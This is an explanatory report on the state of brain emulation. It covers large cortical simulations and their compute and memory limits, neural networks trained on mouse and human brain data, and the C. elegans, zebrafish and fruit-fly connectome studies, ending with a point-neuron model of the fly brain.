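GeekWire reports that the Fugaku model's data came from two of the Allen Institute's public collections. The Cell Types Database contains the shapes and electrical behaviour of individual neurons. The Connectivity Atlas contains tracing experiments, which show how strongly regions connect but not which neurons contact each other. Like Blue Brain's model, the Fugaku model therefore combines measured cells with inferred connections between them.

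According to the Allen Institute, the team simulated the cortex in a resting state. Arkhipov described the run as a technical milestone that gave the team confidence that it could build much larger models. The University of Electro-Communications suggests researchers could use the virtual cortex to watch Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread, or to understand consciousness. This could eventually work for epilepsy, but only after the team has shown that the model responds to disturbances as a mouse does.

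An earlier Allen Institute model, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, went through more of this testing. Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and others published it in 2020. It simulates one column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons and a surrounding ring of 179,000 point neurons. The modellers adjusted connection strengths layer by layer until the firing resembled recordings from living mice. They then gave the model moving stripes as visual input and varied its wiring to see which versions responded as the animals did. This produced several predictions about connections in the visual cortex, and independent experiments later confirmed some of them.

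A 2023 study, however, compared the model with a different measurement, the flow of electric current at each depth of the cortex, and found that the two did not match. To improve the match, the researchers had to change connection strengths and add feedback connections. A model can therefore produce the right firing rates from the wrong currents. No one has yet tested the much larger Fugaku model this closely.

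| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source of wiring | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,500 | Average anatomy of cortical layers | Several hundred |
| Cerebellum on K, 2020 | 68 billion | About 5 trillion | 80 | Rules for cell types and distances | 578 |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | MRI of fibre bundles | About 65 to 120 |
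| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Tracing between regions | 32 |

Estimates for a human brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain but at most half the synapses. Neuron count is therefore a poor guide to how close a simulation comes to a brain. It is also a poor guide to how hard the simulation is to run, because synapses account for most of the computation.

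These runs are useful tests of the last stage of emulation. They show that software can divide billions of neurons among thousands of processors and deliver the spikes between them, which an emulation would need even with a perfect connectome. They can also show what kinds of activity a certain average wiring tends to produce, but not that a brain with its own particular wiring would behave the same way.

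### Why memory runs short before arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron and its synapses takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range runs from point neurons with simple synapses to five-compartment neurons with synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use. If human neurons cost the same, a real-time simulation of 86 billion of them would need

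- 86 billion × 0.3 million = 2.6 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 0.03 exaFLOP/s, at the low end,
- 86 billion × 4 million = 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 0.34 exaFLOP/s, at the high end, and
- 86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, can perform 1.74 exaFLOP/s (1.74 × 10^18 operations a second) and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. That is at least five times the arithmetic in the higher estimate of what is needed, but only about twice the memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia graphics processor, can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, which needs around 10^14 operations a second. But each chip holds only 288 gigabytes, so the mouse's 1 to 2 terabytes of data would fill the memory of four to eight. A human brain's data would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000.

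The memory estimate for a human brain may be too low. Storing one four-byte number per synapse would take 0.4 petabytes for 100 trillion synapses and 4 petabytes for 1,000 trillion. A simulator usually needs more than one number per synapse, for example to record its strength, target and recent activity. IBM's 2009 run used about 16 bytes per synapse, and at that rate a human brain would need 1.6 to 16 petabytes. In 2005, Izhikevich avoided storing the synapses by having his program regenerate the connections at every time step, which is possible only when the wiring is random. An emulator with a measured connectome would have to store it.

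Even when a model fits in memory, moving the data takes longer than calculating with it. To update a synapse, a processor fetches its state from memory, performs a few operations and writes the result back. The Blackwell Ultra reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it needs 36 milliseconds to read all of its memory. Many simulators update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At that rate, a model that filled the chip's memory would run at least 360 times slower than real time, even if the arithmetic took no time.

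Modellers can spread the network over more chips and leave each one partly empty, but the chips must then exchange more data. A neuron's thousands of targets may be on many different processors, and each spike has to reach them before the simulation can pass the spike's scheduled arrival time, so every processor waits for the slowest message. To reduce this traffic, the Fudan team sent spikes between groups of graphics processors first and then distributed them within each group.

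Newer hardware has worsened the imbalance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of memory and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 59,000-fold over 20 years, memory speed 110-fold and link speed 29-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Studies of neural simulators in 2014 and 2020 identified the same bottlenecks.

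A simulation can do less computing by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire twice a second, each synapse is updated twice a second instead of 10,000 times. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such event-driven methods to reduce the computing needed by a factor of roughly 100 or more. These methods work less well for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, and for dense networks in which many cells fire at once. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed for this approach, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and nearly 800 to match even the lowest estimate of its synapses.

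Simulations can require far more computing capacity in practice than the estimates suggest, as the Fugaku run shows. GeekWire gives the machine's capacity as more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. In the 32 seconds it needed for each simulated second, the full machine could have performed about 1.4 trillion operations per neuron, some 350,000 times the higher estimate of 4 million. The simulated neurons had more than the estimate's five compartments, and the run may not have used every processor. But even 500 compartments would increase the computation only about a hundredfold, so much of Fugaku's theoretical capacity probably went unused. At the same efficiency and level of detail, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take roughly 300,000 Fugakus.

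None of these estimates includes long-term learning, neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells or the computing needed to fit a model to data before running it. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would need something like an entire data centre.

### A network trained on mouse vision

Modellers can also ignore wiring and cell structure if they have enough recordings. In April 2025 *Nature* published a model of the mouse visual cortex by Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues. They had used calcium imaging to record about 67,000 neurons, for 900 minutes in total, while mice watched natural films. They also tracked each animal's pupils and running speed, because both affect how the visual cortex responds.

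The model is an artificial neural network with four parts, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe. In simplified form:

h(t) = C(h(t−1), P(film, gaze), M(behaviour))

rᵢ(t) = wᵢ · h(t)

The perspective network uses the pupil's position to calculate which part of the film falls on the mouse's retina. The modulation network summarises the animal's behaviour. Both feed into the core, which keeps a running internal state so that earlier frames can influence the response to later ones. The readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted combination of the core's features, with a separate set of weights for each neuron.

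Training adjusts all these weights until the predictions match the recordings. The researchers trained the core on data from eight mice, assuming that different mice process images in broadly similar ways. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts around it. This gave better predictions than training a network from scratch on one mouse, so much of what the core had learned applied to other mice.

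The researchers scored the model by comparing its predictions with recordings they had kept out of training. A neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and a model given only the stimulus and the animal's behaviour can't predict all of that variation. They therefore divided the correlation between prediction and recording by the highest correlation that the neuron's variability allows. For example, a correlation of 0.3 for a neuron whose maximum is 0.5 gives a normalised score of 0.6.

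The more demanding tests used other types of stimuli, including still photographs, moving dots and artificial noise. Earlier models of the visual cortex could reproduce responses only to the type of stimulus in their training data, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). This model was trained on natural films but also predicted responses to the new types. In tests with simple patterns, the model's neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions as the real ones. The team could also use the readout weights to predict anatomical features, such as a neuron's cell type, and check the predictions against an electron-microscope map of tissue from one of the mice.

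These results are stronger than the Fudan model's match to brain scans because they concern single neurons and conditions outside the training data. They also make the network useful for planning experiments. A researcher can try thousands of images on it, find the one that should excite a certain neuron most, and then show only that image to the mouse. Tolias told Stanford Medicine that an accurate model allows many more experiments, the most promising of which can then be tested "in the real brain".

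However, the network is a simulation, not an emulation, because its core contains no neurons or synapses that correspond to those in the mouse. Researchers therefore can't cut the connections from layer 4 to the layers above and see the response fall, as the Blue Brain team could in its model. The network takes running and eye movements as inputs, so it doesn't explain why the mouse moves. Its weights are fixed after training, so it can't show how the animal learns from what it sees. It also covers less than a thousandth of the mouse's neurons, and the calcium signal used to record them is too slow to show the exact timing of spikes.

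Tolias's team is now extending the approach with transformers, the type of network used in language models. Stanford University's *The Enigma Project* describes networks with about a billion parameters, trained on neural activity, images and behaviour together. More data should improve the predictions, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that even for a roundworm, highly predictive models of this kind would need almost ten times the existing recordings.

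### Stanford's human "digital twin"

Nobody can record tens of thousands of single neurons in a healthy person, so human versions of these models learn from scans. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a network that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. The company calls the network a digital twin of human neural activity. *The Digital Brain Project* (2026), from the Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris, announces the first research teams, chosen from 58 applications, in an open modelling programme with Meta and the Université de Montréal.

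On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a separate effort with a similar name, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The researchers plan to scan roughly 100 people for a total of about 14,000 hours over five years and train a large AI model on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are paying for it, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the budget.

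The project combines two kinds of scan because neither is precise in both space and time. A 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has an unusually strong magnet, can locate activity to about a millimetre, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that take seconds. A wearable helmet of magnetic sensors tracks the fields produced by neurons' electrical currents with millisecond precision, but can't locate their source precisely. Volunteers will have both scans, one after the other, while doing the same kinds of task.

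Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first round, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions about what they remember and describe what they experienced. The team plans to test the model on conditions left out of training and on other laboratories' data, and to compare it with simpler models. The team will release the data and models to other researchers.

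The project's leaders hope eventually to guide treatment. Daniel Yamins, one of the researchers, said they want to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

The Transmitter reported doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. Its demanding schedule requires about 140 hours from each volunteer and an average of 54 hours of usable scans every week for five years. On 11 November, Chan reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone. If the project succeeds, it will produce about 14,000 hours of usable scans. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that all freely accessible archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural recordings from animals and people.

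The scientific doubts are harder to resolve. Stanford's researchers propose that a model made to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scan can, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of firing among them would produce the same signals outside the head. If ten neurons fire 20 spikes a second between them, a scan can't show whether each fired twice or one fired all 20. Behaviour rules out some patterns, and the model's structure will favour others, but a pattern that fits the scans isn't necessarily the one that occurred in the brain.

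Researchers could test this idea directly, on a small scale. During brain surgery, they have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once in a patient, for 10 to 20 minutes. If the Stanford model could predict such recordings without having trained on them, that would be strong evidence that its finer detail is real. The scans also have to be comparable, but someone who watches a scene in the scanner and again under the helmet remembers it the second time, so the two recordings may not capture the same mental process.

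Answering Yamins's question about treatment requires another kind of evidence. A network trained on activity from undisturbed brains learns which patterns of activity occur together, but two regions may be active together because a third drives both. Stimulating one of the two would then have no effect on the other, even if the model predicts an effect. The team could test the model by stimulating a region through the scalp with magnetic pulses and comparing the brain's response with the model's prediction.

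If the tests succeed, doctors could use Stanford's model without knowing how its internal parts relate to neurons. It would begin as a model of about 100 people and would need further data to represent any one patient. It therefore might not qualify as a digital twin under the definition used by University of Warwick researchers, who reserve the term for a model built from one person's brain and updated as new measurements arrive.

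## Predicting activity from wiring in the roundworm and the larval zebrafish

Nobody has emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. This diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect but not what each connection does. Working that out is called the structure-to-function problem. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals spread through the worm's head, and a standard model built from the connectome predicted their results poorly. Researchers can make a similar comparison in the much larger brain of the larval zebrafish, because they can record most of a fish's neurons and then map the wiring of the same animal.

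### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The 1986 diagram combined electron micrographs of several worms and had a large gap in the ventral cord, the nerve along the worm's underside. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), earlier attempts to complete the diagram relied on the unjustified assumption that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. Researchers have since closed the gap, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm connectomes, from both sexes and five stages of development. The wiring varies somewhat from worm to worm, but missing connections are no longer the main obstacle.

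Most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the amount of neurotransmitter a synapse releases varies with the voltage. To model a connection, a researcher needs to know how strongly and how quickly the receiving cell responds across the whole range of voltages. The researcher can make a first guess at the strength from synapse counts, but not at the timing.

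Electron micrographs also don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Modellers infer this from the genes that each cell uses to make neurotransmitters and receptors, but many neurons can send both kinds of signal. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

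Neuropeptides also make activity harder to predict from wiring, because they can carry signals between neurons that have no connection on the map. Neurons often release them away from synapses, from containers called dense-core vesicles. The peptides then diffuse through the surrounding fluid and can act on any cell with the right receptor.

The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder warned that a wiring diagram would not reveal "the dynamics of even two neurons" unless researchers also knew the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of the cells. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) quote them in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*.

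### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues engineered worms in which every neuron contained a protein that activates the cell under purple light, a fluorescent calcium indicator, and coloured labels that helped identify it. They held each worm still under a microscope and focused a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a spot the size of one neuron. They recorded the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds, then stimulated another neuron, chosen mostly at random. Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, and the team recorded 113 worms.

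The team's pooled recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head, with between 1 and 59 measurements per pair. The team called a pair functionally connected if stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's calcium signal, compared with recordings in which they stimulated nothing. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed this test. Many of the other pairs remain undetermined, because they also did not pass a separate test for establishing that a pair did not respond. About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

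A response can also travel through other neurons on the way. In a simplified linear network with a steady input s, the activity r of the neurons is the input plus whatever they receive from one another through the connection weights W:

r = s + W·r, which gives r = s + W·s + W²·s + W³·s + …

W·s is the signal after one connection, W²·s is the signal after two, and so on. Suppose neuron A excites B with a weight of 0.5, B excites C with a weight of 0.5, and A also inhibits C directly with a weight of −0.25. The two routes from A to C cancel, because 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. An experimenter who stimulated A would see no response in C, even though A has a synapse onto C.

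The team therefore simulated the whole network to make the comparison with anatomy fair. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count and its sign from gene-expression data, and made common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated neurons in the simulation and compared the responses with those of the real neurons.

Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, so the wiring carries some information. Across all pairs, however, the anatomical model fit very poorly. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average response for every pair, was below 0 even after the team rescaled the predictions by the best-fitting constant. The team then let the strengths and signs of the connections vary to fit the measurements, without adding any connection that was absent from the connectome. The fit improved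 but was still poor, which suggests that incorrect weights were only part of the problem.

The team tested the role of neuropeptides by repeating the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles, including neuropeptides. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded than in normal worms, and the anatomical model fitted the mutants better, though still not well.

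The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces.

The team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants. These pairs make up about 4 percent of the functional connections. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss any pair that communicates through both synapses and peptides. These signals spread about as fast as other signals, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow modulators.

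Modellers could add a second map for peptides, such as the one for the worm in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023). But a map based on which cells make which peptides and receptors shows only that two cells could communicate. An experimenter still has to stimulate one of them to find out whether they do.

The measured responses also predicted which neurons would become active together in unstimulated worms better than synapse counts or the anatomical model did. Some of this advantage came from selecting the six neurons that produced the best match when driven in the simulation. But the measured responses also did better than anatomy when the team drove all the neurons, according to the study's preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022).

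The engineered worms were less healthy than normal ones and crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second instead of 0.15, so their signals may also differ. The anatomical model depends on assumptions about timing and cell properties that could be wrong. Its low score is therefore evidence against the combination of the connectome and standard assumptions, and a better model might predict activity more accurately from the same wiring. Modelling errors would not explain RID's effects, which the team observed directly.

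### What OpenWorm and BAAIWorm reproduce

OpenWorm, an international open-science project, began simulating the worm before these measurements existed. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, explains how the project joined c302, a model of the neurons, to Sibernetic, a model of the soft body moving through fluid or gel.

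The project's members had fairly solid information about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but much less about its neurons. They listed the ion channels in each cell and used the available connection data. Haspel and colleagues praise this work but argue that "data was the limiting factor all along". They say nobody could have deduced the missing neural properties from the worm's behaviour, because many combinations of those properties produce the same movement, as they do in the lobster's stomach circuit.

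BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group in Beijing published in December 2024, has more detailed neurons. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes multi-compartment neurons joined by synapses and gap junctions, and a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The concentration of food around the worm affects its neurons, which contract the muscles and move the body to where the concentration is different. The group adjusted settings such as connection weights and synaptic delays until the neurons' electrical behaviour matched observations of real worms.

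The simulated worm crawls, and its movement changes when the modellers disrupt its synapses. Its senses are greatly simplified. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) considers OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable achievements given their limited funding, but describes the resulting behaviour as "limited and often inaccurate".

Even accurate crawling would be weak evidence that the neural model is right, because a network with enough adjustable settings can learn to control a body it didn't evolve to control. In another experiment, researchers used the worm's connectome as the brain of a simulated fly and trained the combined model until it walked realistically.

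The atlas provides a stricter test, because modellers can stimulate each simulated neuron and check whether the same cells respond as in the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) makes this comparison, but only for a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

### A plan to measure every neuron's effects

Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the missing data directly. For every neuron, they want an input-output function that predicts its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it through synapses or peptides. Recording alone can't show which neurons drive which. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, but stimulating neurons during the recording improved them much more.

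They would also stimulate neurons in combination, since some cells may respond only when two inputs arrive together. They estimate about 90,000 pairwise stimulations. To avoid aiming a laser at each cell, they suggest breeding worms in which every neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. Each worm would have two such neurons on average, and the roughly 13 percent with none could serve as controls. A machine would move paralysed worms under a microscope ten at a time. After the recordings, technicians could use expansion microscopy on some of the worms to map their connections and important molecules.

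Haspel and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the work would need 900,000 seconds (only 250 hours) of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. The estimate depends on how complicated the worm's neurons turn out to be. The experiment would become much larger if many cells responded only to particular groups of three neurons, because the worm's 302 neurons form about 4.5 million such groups. The plan also leaves out learning, which takes longer than the recordings would last.

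Stimulating everything would not work in a human brain, where a cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs. Haspel and colleagues hope instead to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's effects from a connectome labelled with molecules, and then apply this to larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend the same strategy for small animals in general. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Kording (2025) renewed the call to begin with the worm.

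### How a connectome reduces the work in a fly

The number of possible effects of one neuron on another grows with the square of the number of neurons. A fly has roughly 10^5 neurons and therefore about 10^10 possible effects. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues call the full set of these causal effects the "effectome" in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024). Only about 0.01 percent of pairs of neurons in the fly brain form a synapse, which leaves about a million likely direct effects.

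Their method uses a laser to separate cause from coincidence. Suppose the laser stimulates neuron X with a random signal L, and a hidden input Z reaches both X and another neuron, Y. If β is the effect of X on Y, then

X = L + Z
Y = β·X + Z

If L and Z are independent and each has a variance of 1, an ordinary regression of Y on X gives cov(X, Y)/var(X) = β + 0.5, which is 0.5 even when X has no influence on Y. Because the experimenter controls L and L is independent of Z, dividing cov(L, Y) by cov(L, X) gives β. Statisticians call L an instrumental variable.

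This estimate is right on average but noisy. Most of the 10^10 true effects are zero, and small errors in all of them add up to more than the real effects. The researchers therefore combine each measurement with an expectation based on the connectome. For two neurons without a synapse, the expected effect is zero, and the combined estimate is roughly

β(combined) = β(measured) · v/(v + n)

Here n is the variance of the measurement noise, and v sets how far the researchers expect such effects to differ from zero. If v is 0.01 and n is 1, a chance reading of 0.5 shrinks to 0.005. If more data reduces n to 0.001 and the reading is still 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.45. The connectome therefore greatly reduces the data the researchers need, but they can still find an effect that it missed. For neurons that do share synapses, the expected effect depends on the number of synapses and on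 whether those synapses are probably excitatory or inhibitory.

Pospisil and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fly brain of 121,327 neurons by stimulating one neuron and recording all of them. For the same amount of data, using the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold. Without the connectome, estimates from even the longest simulated experiment explained none of the variation in the neuron's effects.

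The result still needs confirmation in living flies. The researchers created the simulated effects by distorting the connectome, so the connectome was bound to be a useful guide to them. The worm atlas suggests that it could be a worse guide in a real animal. The estimates would then still converge on the truth, but more slowly. The simulations also considered only effects that arrive within a millisecond, and the method would have to be extended to detect slower peptide signals.

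The connectome can also help researchers decide which neurons to study first. Pospisil and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that the fly's wiring would sustain, using the rule r(t+1) = W·r(t), where r is the neurons' activity and W is the matrix of connections between them. Some patterns keep their shape and only grow or shrink by a constant factor at each step, and those with the largest factors should affect the brain most. On average, about 50 neurons accounted for most of each of the ten strongest patterns. In a group of 50, there are 2,450 possible effects of one neuron on another, few enough to measure. But the thousandth-largest factor is still about a tenth of the largest, so a full account of the brain would require many such groups.

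### Forecasting the activity of a whole fish brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, and their neurons, unlike most worm neurons, fire spikes similar to those in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations based on a connectome accurately predicted activity in the zebrafish circuit that holds the eyes in position between movements. Another model, simZFish, connects a simple neural network to a virtual body and eyes. It reproduces the way a larva swims to keep up with a moving scene, and its developers have used it to control a swimming robot.

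In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set modellers the more general task of forecasting activity throughout the brain. They fixed the head of a six-day-old larva in place, left its tail free, and showed it nine kinds of visual scene. Electrical signals from the tail indicated how hard the fish was trying to swim, and the scene moved accordingly. For about two hours, a microscope swept a thin sheet of laser light through the brain, producing a three-dimensional image every 0.9 seconds. Software then corrected for gradual changes in the brain's shape and extracted the calcium signals of 71,721 neurons.

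A model receives either 4 images, covering less than 4 seconds, or 256, covering almost 4 minutes, and predicts the activity of every neuron in the next 32 images, or about half a minute. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity. Models train on 70 percent of the data from each of eight kinds of scene. The ninth kind is used only for testing.

For comparison, the team used two forecasts that need no training. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other uses the neuron's average response to the same point in a repeated stimulus. Most of the trained models did better than these overall, but with only 4 images as input, just 53 of 120 model runs beat the stimulus average at predicting half a minute ahead. Longer input improved the more distant predictions, and most of the models then performed about equally well.

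Models that combined information from different neurons did not clearly outperform those that predicted each neuron's activity from its own past. Neurons influence one another, so the models were probably missing useful information, although much of that influence may also have been invisible at one image every 0.9 seconds. With short input, the best model was a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional images. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region probably involved in learning and memory.

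Nobody knows how accurate a forecast could be, because some brain activity is random and some depends on smells, sounds or neuromodulators that the team did not record. The score also favours cautious predictions. Suppose a neuron is silent except for a burst of size 1 in one of the 32 images. A model that predicts no activity has an average error of 1/32, while a model that predicts the burst one image late has an error of 2/32, even though it captures more of what the neuron did. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures of how realistic the predicted activity is.

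After the recording, they imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, at a resolution high enough to show synapses. Specialists were proofreading the reconstruction in March 2025, and Schons described it as still under way that October. The benchmark's first results therefore came from models without access to the wiring, and it was not yet known whether this fish's connectome would improve the forecasts.

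With a finished connectome, modellers could identify the sensory neurons and treat their activity as input instead of predicting it. They could also limit which neurons influence one another in the model, much as Pospisil and colleagues do for the fly. To test whether the wiring itself helps, they could train the same model with the real connectome and with a shuffled one that has the same number of connections.

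The fish's wiring may predict activity better than the worm's does. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing peptides may work especially well in an animal as small as the worm, and could be slower or weaker in larger brains. But if the real connectome predicted activity no better than the shuffled one, the reason could be the slow recording as well as the wiring, because the images are too far apart to show the order in which connected neurons fire.

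## The complete fruit fly map and the models run on it

The adult fruit fly's brain is the largest to have been completely mapped at the level of synapses. Researchers published a map of a female's brain in 2024 and one of a male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026. A very simple model built on the female map predicted how living flies would respond in most of the feeding and grooming experiments used to test it. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and people then disputed whether the result was an "upload".

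### FlyWire's map of a female brain

The female map began with electron-microscope images of one fly's brain, which another group had already made public. The FlyWire project realigned the images, segmented them automatically and put the result online, where fly laboratories, paid teams and volunteers proofread it (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). Proofreading took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

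The team proofread 826 neurons again as a check, and little changed. The map is less complete for synapses. Software detected about 130 million in the images. The sending side belonged to a proofread neuron in 94 percent of cases, but the receiving side did in only 45 percent, because most receiving sites lie on thin twigs that nobody had reattached. The map therefore contains 54.5 million synapses, about 42 percent of those detected.

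These losses matter most for weak connections. If each synapse had an independent 42 percent chance of getting into the map, two neurons joined by two synapses would appear unconnected about a third of the time. Two neurons joined by ten would appear unconnected less than half a percent of the time. The software also marks some synapses that don't exist, so Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five. The images were not sharp enough to show electrical synapses.

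### A male brain joined to its nerve cord

FlyWire's map stops at the neck. About 1,300 neurons carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Researchers had mapped nerve cords from other flies, but they had to match cell types across animals to follow a signal from brain to leg.

The male map includes the brain, the nerve cord and an intact neck. It has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the work. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, that seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue. For 40 percent of synapses, both ends belonged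 to proofread neurons, about the same share as in FlyWire.

The joined map shows loops that run through both brain and cord. A male fly courts by vibrating a wing to produce a song. Berg and colleagues found neurons that run from the song-producing circuits in the cord to the song-detecting circuits in the brain, which connect back onto those neurons. They suggest that this loop may help a male distinguish his own song from another's.

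The map also allowed the first comparison of whole male and female brains at the level of synapses. Just under 5 percent of neurons in the male brain have no female counterpart or have one with a different shape, and 12 percent show differences in wiring, compared with 4 percent in the female brain. The differences are concentrated in regions involved in decisions and the control of behaviour, while sensory and motor neurons are mostly the same in both sexes.

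### How alike two flies' wiring is

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel et al., 2024) compared FlyWire with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. It grouped neurons into types and checked whether a connection between two types in one brain also appeared in the other. FlyWire contained 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections. The two sides of the FlyWire brain differed almost as much from each other, as about 60 percent of the connections on one side were also present on the other.

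The mismatches were mostly among weak connections. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 percent chance of appearing on a given side of the FlyWire brain. Connections with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90 percent of the time. These stronger connections make up 16 percent of all connections but contain 79 percent of the synapses, so most of a fly's synapses belong to wiring that it shares with other flies.

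Some of the remaining differences are real. For example, one visual neuron normally has a copy on each side of the brain, but the male fly had it on only one side, probably because of an error in development. Other differences come from how the brains were mapped. When Berg and colleagues compared the early smell circuits of all three brains, FlyWire's differed from both the male's and the hemibrain's, even though FlyWire and the hemibrain both came from females. They attribute this to differences in microscopy and segmentation.

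A modeller who wants to emulate a typical fly can therefore rely on one animal's strong connections. Emulating a particular fly is harder, because the weak connections that distinguish it from other flies are also the least reliably mapped.

### A brain model with one fitted number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the female map into a working model with as few additions as possible. They used an earlier version of FlyWire, with 127,400 proofread neurons. Most of the neurons it lacked were light-sensing cells in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

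Every neuron in the model is the same kind of leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the input it has recently received, also in millivolts. The voltage responds with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, the input to each neuron i that it contacts changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

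wⱼᵢ = (sign of j) × (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The synapse counts come from the map, and the signs come from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate get a minus sign, which makes them inhibitory, and all others get a plus. Earlier studies of flies supplied the voltages and time constants. The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, choosing a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a feeding motor neuron, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

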